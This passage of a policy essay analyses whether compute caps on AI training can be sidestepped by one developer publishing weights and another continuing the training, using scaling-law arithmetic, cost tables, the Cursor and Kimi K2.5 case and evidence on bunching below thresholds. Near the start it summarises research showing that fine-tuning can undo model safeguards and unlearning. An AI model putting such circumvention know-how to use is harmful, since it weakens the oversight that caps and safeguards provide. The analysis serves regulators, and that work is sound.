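This is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, which would mostly have shown that it refuses dangerous requests. But the researchers asked whether someone could turn gpt-oss into a specialist in two subjects. They didn't try a second round of general pre-training, so the study gives little idea of what gpt-oss would be like with twice the compute.

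Most other research on tampering covers even less training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reported more success from removing documents about biological threats before pre-training. Its models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. That is a severe test by the standards of the field, but it added only about 0.05% to the roughly 550 billion tokens the models had already learned from. A developer that doubles the training can put back everything the filter removed.

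The survey by Casper and colleagues concludes that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The developer releasing the weights can at most hope to make this expensive. Filtering the training data doesn't always do even that, since Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

To test what its model becomes after another 0.95 units of training, A would also have to build the 1.90-unit model that the cap forbids. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the extra training would cost about $950 million at MIRI's price. A could legally train only up to 1.00 units, and would have to guess the rest from smaller experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

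Training techniques also improve after the test. A can only try those that exist when it publishes, while B can wait two years and use better ones. Ivanov's result suggests that this matters even without further pre-training.

Advance testing works better with a limit on how much training others may add to a published model. If that limit is 0.10 units, A knows how much lawful further training its tests must account for. A regulator could authorise A to train slightly over the cap in a secure facility, test the 1.05-unit version, and then delete it. This testing would cover B if B obeys the limit, but not a developer that ignores it.

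### A lower limit for published models

If A can't test what its model might become, a regulator could instead set a lower compute cap for models whose weights are published. The cap for models that stay on their developers' servers would remain at 1 unit. A developer that continued training a published model would then have to supply more of the compute itself.

The table uses a cap of 10^27 FLOP and MIRI's price. The last column assumes that B's compute count starts at zero, so B may add a full unit of its own.

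| Limit for published models | What B must add to reach the cap | Cost to B | Most that B's model can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $50 million | 1.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $500 million | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | $900 million | 1.10 |

With a limit of 0.10, A's release saves B only a tenth of the work, and a developer with $900 million to spend on computing could nearly have afforded to train from scratch. The limit should apply to publishing, whatever A intended during training, because A could otherwise say that it changed its mind.

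The limit also has to count all the training a model has received, whoever did it. If it counted only each developer's own training, ten developers could add 0.10 units each, publish every time, and bring the model to 1.00. If it counts everything, B can't lawfully publish the 1.10-unit model, so unrelated companies would have no new weights to continue training. This would stop companies from taking turns without communicating. B could still pass the weights to a third company in private, but the two would have to deal with each other, and investigators could look for the contracts and payments.

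A strict limit on open releases would restrict everyone who uses open models for purposes other than training past the cap. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the best, and a strict limit would prevent them from getting such models. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 0.10 times the cap would still allow open models trained with five times the compute of GPT-4. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same limit would be 10^23 FLOP. R1, which is already public, used about forty times that much.

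## How much continued training gains compared with training from scratch

A strict limit on open releases is hard to justify if nobody can gain much by continuing to train a model near the cap. With 0.95 units of its own compute, B could train a new model about as good as A's. Continuing A's model is better only if B's training adds to what A's training achieved. Some of it might not, because A has usually wound down its training run by the time it publishes, B lacks A's data, and A chose the number of weights to suit its own budget.

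### Restarting a finished run

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it, and most published models have reached the end of this schedule. If B continues at A's final rate, the model learns slowly, but if B raises the rate, the larger changes can erase some of what the model has learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

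A badly chosen learning rate can lower a model's scores without ruining it. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) continued training a model with 8 billion weights on 55 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Its average test score was 51.3 at the best rate they tried, 51.0 at a rate slightly below the best, and 47.6 at ten times the best rate. They predicted the best rate from trials on much smaller models, so B wouldn't have to find it by testing different rates on copies of A's model.

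The usual remedy is to raise the learning rate and lower it again, while mixing some of the old data in with the new (called replay). Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, using a setup close to the two-developer example. They trained models on one large dataset until the learning rate had fallen, then continued training on a second. For comparison, they trained models of the same size from scratch on both datasets together.

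With 5% replay, the continued models had about the same final loss and average test score as the ones trained from scratch, at both 405 million and 10 billion weights. Switching from English to German also worked at the smaller size, with 25% replay. Without such measures, continued training tends to do much worse than retraining.

So splitting a training run in two can work almost as well as a single run, at least at this scale. Training 10 billion weights on 200 billion new tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of MIRI's proposed cap. Ibrahim and colleagues also had the original data to replay. B could substitute public web text, which probably resembles much of A's data, but that text couldn't replace anything A had licensed or written itself.

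Continued training sometimes goes wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how developers added thousands of new tokens to an existing model's vocabulary to adapt it to Indian languages. The model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of picking the sensible ending to a passage, immediately fell from 79.0% to 71.5%. A bug in the training code then slowly changed weights that the developers meant to keep fixed, and the score fell to 34.0%, not far above guessing. After they fixed the bug and changed the early part of the training, the score returned to 79.0%.

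B may also lack A's optimiser state, the record of how each weight has been changing. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that without it, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates. But the record is a running average, and with common settings it mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, so B can build a new one while it is still raising the learning rate. Importing a model without this record is already common, according to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026). A developer can also get a head start on the new record by measuring how a few batches of data would move the weights. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) used this method, along with some leftover state, to switch from one optimiser to another.

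A can spare B most of this trouble. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a schedule that holds the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, and calls it the new standard for large-scale pre-training. Developers can save the model at any point in the steady phase and continue training from there. If A publishes a copy saved just before the rate falls, B can continue almost as if the run had never stopped. A can also publish the finished model for its ordinary users.

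B can estimate the benefit in advance. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fitted a formula to the improvement in small models as they continued training on long documents. The formula accurately predicted the improvement from a run of about 100 billion tokens, more than eight times as long as any run used to fit it.

### A model of the wrong size

B can choose a new learning rate but inherits the number of weights A chose. The best number grows with the compute budget, so a model that suits 0.95 units of compute is too small for 1.90. The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much this raises the loss.

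DeepMind's original version of the law had a mistake in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that they didn't fit DeepMind's formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Above the floor of 1.8172, the other two terms make up the reducible loss: one shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the other shrinks as it sees more text.

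Suppose A chose N and D to get the lowest loss for its budget, with compute equal to 6 × N × D. Then the text term makes up this share of the reducible loss:

0.3478 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.487.

If B doubles the total compute without changing the number of weights, D doubles and only the text term shrinks. The reducible loss falls by

0.487 × (1 − 2^(−0.3658)) ≈ 10.9%.

If one developer had spent the doubled budget on a new model of the best size, both terms would have shrunk. The exponent for compute is then 0.3478 × 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.178, and the reducible loss falls by

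1 − 2^(−0.178) ≈ 11.6%.

The table extends this to larger continuations. The last column gives the compute that a single well-planned run would need to match B's model.

| Total compute, starting from 0.95 | Fall in reducible loss, same size | Fall with a new model of the best size | Matching run from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 (double) | 10.9% | 11.6% | 1.82 |
| 3.80 (four times) | 19.4% | 21.9% | 3.18 |
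| 9.50 (ten times) | 27.7% | 33.7% | 5.88 |

If B doubles the compute used to train A's model, it adds 0.95 units and gets the benefit of 0.87, so it wastes about 9%. At ten times the compute it wastes over 40%, and more training text can't remove the 51% of the reducible loss that comes from having too few weights. But B's realistic alternative is to train a new model with its own 0.95 units, and continuing A's model gives it almost twice that much effective compute.

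These figures assume that restarting carries no penalty, that B has fresh text of the same kind, and that the formula holds for models far larger than those it was fitted to. The choice of fit matters less than these assumptions. DeepMind's original fit gives 9.7% instead of 10.2% for a doubling, and 26.1% instead of 30.0% for a tenfold increase. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a newer formula, found that on one large dataset the Chinchilla formula's errors were about twice as large as its own when predicting the effect of more data than the fit had covered. This is a reason to trust the tenfold row less than the doubling row.

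A may also not have chosen the best model size for its training budget. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheaper to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla recommendation. By the corrected formula, doubling its training would cut the reducible loss by only about 3.5%, so such a model is a poor starting point for further training at the same size.

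If developer A is planning a handoff to B, it would instead pick the best model size for 1.90 units from the start. Its model would then have about 43% more weights than is best for 0.95 units. This makes its reducible loss at release only 0.8% higher than it could have been, and there is no size penalty once B has finished training. An investigator would have trouble using the model's size to prove that A planned the handoff, because developers often misjudge the best size by more than this.

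B could also enlarge the model, for instance by inserting layers that initially leave its output unchanged and then training them. Pistillo and Villalobos, who proposed the 15% rule, estimate that such expansion saves 20–76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and even the low end of that range would be worthwhile.

Finding enough text could be a bigger problem than model size. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the best model for 0.95 units has about 93 billion weights and is trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. B can find another 1.7 trillion without much difficulty. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives about 3 trillion weights and 49 trillion tokens. B would have a hard time finding another 49 trillion tokens of good text that A hasn't already used, and may not know what A used.

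If B trains on a different kind of text from A, A's compute may be worth much less to B. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a new model trained only on their mix of web text, mathematics and code would need 7 × 10^20 FLOP to predict that mix as well as the 8-billion-weight model already did. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training the 8-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 400 times as much.

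The estimate suggests that for a specialised purpose, most of the useful compute could be B's. An inherited ledger that adds A's FLOP to B's would then overstate the result, probably by a lot. But the estimate comes from models with at most 500 million weights, and a new model trained only on this mix would know little else, so the other 99.8% wasn't necessarily wasted.

### Harder to fine-tune

More pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens then did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and only about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy had been the best.

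They then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, to look for the cause. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more a given change to its weights damaged it, even when the change was random noise.

This effect probably matters for small models with very long training and not for a large one that just fits under a cap. It could make a handoff less useful, because B will usually want to fine-tune the model after doubling its pre-training. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, but Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. The Chinchilla recommendation is around 20 tokens per weight, and doubling the training at the same size raises that to 40.

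This effect also seems avoidable. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the falling learning rate at the end of pre-training, which leaves the model more sensitive to small changes in its weights. When they fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each, lower learning rates preserved more of the models' general ability for the same progress on the new task. So B could fine-tune at a low learning rate, or start from a copy that A saved before lowering the rate in pre-training.

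### Reinforcement learning on someone else's model

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text, since B needs tasks whose results a program can check rather than trillions of new tokens. It can also improve a model a lot with little compute. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors give the example of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 base model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. This took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

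In the two-developer example, pre-training the model further with a fifth of A's compute, or 0.19 units, would bring its total to 1.14 units. By the Chinchilla formula, this would cut the reducible loss by about 3%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works unusually well on competition mathematics, and some of the improvement probably came from teaching the model to use knowledge it already had. The early gains are also the easiest, so B would gain less if A had already done a lot of reinforcement learning before publishing. A developer that wanted others to continue could spend its whole budget on pre-training and leave the easy gains to them.

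B could also use more than a fifth of the compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI and its co-authors reported in 2025 that developers were increasing the compute they used for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, and that it could soon make up most of total training compute.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

At least one company has already continued training somebody else's model to well over double its original training compute. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched the model Composer 2. The announcement presented it as Cursor's own work and didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

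VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this when he routed the tool's traffic through a server on his own machine and saw "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the model's identifier. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders said that not mentioning it had been a mistake. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. A developer evading a cap would presumably follow Fynn's suggestion to Cursor and "at least rename the model ID".

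eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor vice president Lee Robinson's estimate that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. His figure is rough and could change a lot depending on whether it includes the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. If it is right, Cursor added about three times the compute it inherited. The same proportion would take A's model from 0.95 to 3.80 units.

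Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training, continued pre-training, mostly on code, and then reinforcement learning on programming tasks like those its customers set. To test whether the first stage helped the second, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller open model from Alibaba's Qwen series, with different amounts of continued pre-training followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better base knowledge reliably makes a better agent, but three versions of one small model are thin evidence that the effect is reliable.

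The gains over Kimi depend heavily on the test. Moonshot's own figures for its model are in brackets.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |

Composer 2's biggest improvement over Kimi is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and used to guide the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scores barely higher than Moonshot reported for Kimi. Four times the compute made Kimi much better at Cursor's kind of programming, but the tests give little evidence about whether it became more capable in general.

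Cursor then trained the same weights further than before. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the new model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which would mean that Cursor added almost six times the compute used to train the checkpoint. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a weak source for this, Cursor's chart splits the other 15% evenly between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If so, Moonshot had already doubled Kimi K2's compute to make Kimi K2.5.

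The two Composer models also suggest that missing optimiser state isn't much of an obstacle. Cursor continued the pre-training with the AdamW optimiser for Composer 2 and with Muon for Composer 2.5. The two optimisers store different kinds of state, so at least one of the runs must have started without matching state, whatever Moonshot had used.

For its next model, Cursor is training a much larger network from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the size calculation, training from scratch would be the better choice for a jump that big, but Cursor had other reasons to do so. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor has told two US House committees it may phase out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk.

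Kimi is also an imperfect stand-in for A's model. Moonshot released it as a finished product, had no cap to stay below, and, as far as anyone knows, didn't intend for Cursor to train it past one. A developer planning a handoff could have made continued training easier by using a larger network and providing a copy saved before the learning rate fell. Nobody trained a model of the same kind from scratch with Cursor's full compute budget, so we can't tell how much of the added compute Cursor wasted.

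### DeepSeek's own models

DeepSeek has had the advantages that Cursor lacked, because it continued training its own models. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek took a copy of DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning rate fell and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them replayed from the original data. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. DeepSeek also made R1-Zero by continuing to train its own V3 base model, and it knew exactly how it had trained that model.

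A could privately give a secret partner its data, its optimiser state and any saved copy of the model, which would put the partner in DeepSeek's position. A stranger would have only what A published, and so would be in Cursor's position.

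## Whether developers would have reason to do it, and how hard it is to organise

The developer that releases the weights needs a reason to give away a model trained with nearly all the compute the law allows, and whoever continues the training needs a reason to pay for the rest of it and enough chips to do it.

### Why a developer might not bother

Once A publishes the weights, its competitors get them on the same day as B and can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, A would be giving them about $950 million worth of computing at MIRI's price.

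B also has no obligation to give anything back. Cursor sells access to Composer 2 through its own product and hasn't published the weights. Moonshot, which made the base model, responded to the launch by praising "the open model ecosystem we love to support", as Willison records. It got publicity and perhaps some money from its partnership with Fireworks AI, but as far as anyone knows it didn't get the improved model.

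A's decision can be written as a simple inequality. Let L be the profit A loses by publishing, q the chance that somebody continues the training, G the value of the finished model, and s the share of that value that reaches A. Publishing in the hope of a continuation pays only if

q × s × G > L.

Suppose A would lose $500 million, there is a 20% chance that a stranger, B, continues the training, and A would get a tenth of the benefit. The finished model would then have to be worth more than $25 billion for A to gain. These numbers are invented, but the chance that B continues and A's share of the benefit are both likely to be small when B is a stranger.

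A developer willing to break the law has simpler options. It could keep training in its own data centre and lie about the total compute, or send the weights to B privately. Publishing makes sense only for a developer that wants the larger model to exist and wants a legal defence.

Finally, the sceptic argues that B can't hide. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24. B's cluster is subject to the same cap as A's, so an inspector who finds it can stop the training.

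That works under an inherited ledger. Under a fresh ledger, B's 0.95-unit run is lawful, so finding the cluster, though easy, would not reveal a violation.

### Who might do it anyway

If A owns B, A gets all the benefit and can be sure that B will continue, but it also has to pay for the second stage. Under the 10^27 cap, the finished model would have to earn the group about $1.45 billion more than it would get by publishing nothing and stopping at 0.95. That would cover the $500 million in profit lost by publishing the weights and $950 million in computing, and it is far less than $25 billion. Competitors would still get the 0.95-unit model, but only the group would have the 1.90-unit one. An affiliate rule is aimed at this case, so the group would also have to expect a penalty.

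Some companies lose little by publishing weights because they already do it. Chip makers and cloud companies sell more when other people train and run open models, so L could even be negative for them. Publishing can also help developers with few chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told an audience at the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). Chan, an analyst interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, says publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

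Chan was talking about companies that host the finished model for customers, but the same thing has happened with training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, as Cursor's vice president said according to eWeek, the total was

5.8 × 10^24 / 0.25 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

So a developer that was short of chips published a model trained with a little over half of 10^25 FLOP, and an American company took it to more than twice that figure. If Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 was 85%, that model used about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. There is no sign that anyone planned this to avoid a rule. Wanting a good coding model was reason enough for Cursor, and its share of Composer 2's compute would have cost only about $17 million at MIRI's price. The following month, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor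 Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Most of that value was presumably in the product and its customers, but the price suggests that B may not need much encouragement.

Governments are the other group with a motive. South Korea is paying for "sovereign" models so that it doesn't depend on American or Chinese ones. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of them, a model with 688 billion weights that its developers planned to train for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. With MIRI's assumptions about how efficiently the chips run, this is at most about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25, such a project would reach 0.70 units starting from scratch and 1.65 starting from A's model.

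A country outside the agreement doesn't need a scheme to exceed the cap legally. A member country would have to enforce the cap against a project it was funding, and might not check carefully for violations. The Korean project is ordinary pre-training, and nobody has suggested that it is meant to evade a cap.

### Avoiding paperwork and avoiding a ban

If the tests and reports required above a trigger threshold needed twenty full-time staff at $500,000 each, which is probably an overestimate, staying below the threshold would save a developer $10 million a year. A developer that normally sells access to its models wouldn't give away one trained with close to 10^26 FLOP to save that amount.

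It could just train a little less. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 0.95 units of compute has a reducible loss only

0.95^(−0.178) − 1 ≈ 0.9%

higher than one with a full unit. Stopping short is so cheap that even a small compliance cost might make it worthwhile, and no one else has to be involved.

A trigger could matter more to companies that publish anyway, since crossing the European line also costs them their open-source exemptions.

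Under a prohibition, the gain is a model that lawful competitors can't match until research catches up. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then a lawful developer can match a model with twice its compute after

12 × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months.

Companies and governments care about leads even this short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. A single successful handoff could therefore produce a lead longer than either gap. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and if that restriction worked, the lead would last much longer.

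### What the second stage costs

MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP is based on the cloud company CoreWeave's October 2025 price for B200 chips. Scher and colleagues assumed that training would use 8-bit numbers and run at half of the chips' peak speed. A B200's peak is about 4.5 × 10^15 such operations a second, so at half that speed 10^24 FLOP takes around 123,000 chip-hours, and a million dollars is roughly $8 per chip-hour. At $4 per chip-hour, the same training would cost half as much.

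The figure is now over a year old. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices followed, the cost of 10^24 FLOP fell over the next fourteen months to

$1,000,000 / 1.49^(14/12) ≈ $630,000.

A common estimate in 2024 put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, the figure that California's vetoed SB 1047 also used. The same adjustment lowers that to about $40 million, while scaling up the updated MIRI price gives $63 million. The true cost is probably around these two figures, though rents can stay high when many companies want the same chips. Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments or data.

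The table shows what B would need to add 0.95 units. The last column assumes that B wants to finish in 90 days.

| Cap (FLOP) | Cost at MIRI's 2025 price | Updated cost | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $950,000 | $600,000 | 54 |
| 10^25 | $9.5 million | $6 million | 540 |
| 10^26 | $95 million | $60 million | 5,400 |
| 10^27 | $950 million | $600 million | 54,000 |

At 10^24, thousands of companies and some individuals could pay for the second stage. They might do it out of curiosity or because they disagree with the cap, so the original developer's lack of a commercial motive isn't very reassuring. At 10^27, B would need about 8% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, for three months. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so B would need slightly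 more than all of it.

When Epoch AI searched for very large models in 2025, it listed only seven companies as known to have enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. The list would be longer now, but a regulator could still watch every company on it. Most of these companies could afford to train their own model up to the cap, so they would need A's weights only to go beyond it.

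### A hundred weeks in a row

Under a low cap, B could try to avoid attention by using very few chips. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin at clusters of 16 H100s. On a cluster that size, each unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 7.3 days and cost about $10,000, which a hobbyist could afford. But the hundred runs needed to add 10^24 FLOP would take two years, and recruiting more people wouldn't shorten that, because each run needs the weights from the one before. If each handover took two days for publishing, downloading and restarting, the total would be 930 days, or about two and a half years.

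Using more chips would shorten each run. With 160 H100s, a run takes under 18 hours and a hundred consecutive runs take 73 days, but a cluster of that size would be monitored. Training in parallel over the internet would remove the need to wait, though it is a different tactic with its own technical problems.

Small clusters also run out of memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the proposed changes and the optimiser's records. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which would be filled by a model of about 80 billion weights. Training Llama 3.1 405B would need about five times as much memory. Methods such as keeping some of the data on ordinary computers or training only a small set of added weights reduce the memory needed, but they make training slower or limit what the model can learn.

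The participants would also have to agree on what to teach the model. If one week's volunteer trains it on legal documents and the next on Japanese fiction, they may undo some of each other's work. Someone would have to choose the data and settings for two years, and that person would be an obvious target for investigators.

If training methods improve at the usual rate, then after two years anyone could match the results of the original methods with about a ninth of the compute. The volunteers could adopt better methods along the way, but so could everyone else, and a newcomer wouldn't have to spend two years catching up. So a long chain of tiny runs mainly makes sense if research has stalled.

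### How people behave just below a line

Economists have good evidence that people and companies stay just below thresholds. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied income tax in Pakistan, where the tax rate on a person's whole income rose at certain incomes. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. For example, self-employed people paid 5% of their income if they earned up to 300,000 rupees and 7.5% if they earned more. Someone at 300,000 who earned one more rupee owed another 7,500 in tax, and had to earn about 308,100 to be as well off as before.

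Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the notches, a pattern called bunching. But in the ranges just above, where earning less would have left people with more money, about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed didn't respond to the notch. Many probably didn't know about it or couldn't adjust their income that precisely.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a similar pattern among French companies. A company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Well over twice as many firms reported 49 employees as reported 50. The paper estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, so a fairly small cost was enough to keep many companies from growing.

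AI developers should find it easier to stay just below a threshold than Pakistani taxpayers did. They plan the compute for a large run months ahead, employ lawyers who know the thresholds, and can stop training whenever they want. If a law made crossing a compute threshold expensive, a group of training runs at 95% of that threshold would be unsurprising.

But the French firms mostly did without a fiftieth employee, rather than counting on someone else to hire the rest. These studies are evidence that A would stop just below a cap, which an honest developer would also do. They give little reason to think that A would then arrange for someone else to continue training.

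### Open models near 10^25 and 10^26

If developers were already avoiding the European threshold, we would expect many open models just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above. Epoch AI's estimates for some of the best-known open models don't show this pattern.

| Open model | Year | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
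| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Open releases cluster at about half the 10^25 threshold. At least thirteen releases between January 2025 and January 2026 fall between 3 and 6 × 10^24. A developer that only wanted to stay under the threshold could have used nearly twice as much compute. Many of the thirteen are updates of the same model, so they represent fewer than thirteen separate decisions. GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 all have the same compute estimate, so the figures may leave out any compute that later training added.

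There is no obvious gap just above the line either. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, open and closed, puts six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. Some of these came out before the EU adopted its law, so they aren't strong evidence that developers ignore it.

The data are also too imprecise to settle the question. Epoch AI says that its "Confident" estimates are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even for Llama 3 70B, which has a "Confident" estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25. For GPT-4.5, two of Epoch's lists give 6.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^26. Tax records are accurate enough to show people stopping a few rupees short of a notch, but no comparable records exist for training compute.

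At 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, there are no known open models close enough to form a cluster. The largest open release as of July 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By the usual formula, counting only the weights in use, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after

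10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Large models are commonly trained on that much text, so K3 is probably over the European threshold. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A shortage of chips explains the cluster around 4 or 5 × 10^24 at least as well as regulation does. Most of these models are Chinese, and American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Epoch AI calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined.

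The developers have also settled on similar designs. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token, so its estimated training compute corresponds to about 30 trillion tokens. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run and have a similar amount of good text will end up using similar amounts of training compute. OpenAI had far more computing power than its Chinese competitors, but it made gpt-oss-120b small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

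Staying under a fixed trigger also becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as other models grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two had passed 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. A developer still stopping at 0.95 × 10^25 would then be competing with many larger models. Kumar and Manning also warn that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, in which case the data would omit some models that developers kept private.

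Handoffs would be hard to find in these lists. Epoch AI doesn't count later versions of a model above 10^25 as separate models, and a company that continues someone else's training may not say so, as Cursor didn't at first. A change in a threshold would provide better evidence. If a legislature raised its threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 and the cluster of open models moved up with it within a year or so, a shortage of chips would be a much less convincing explanation for the cluster.
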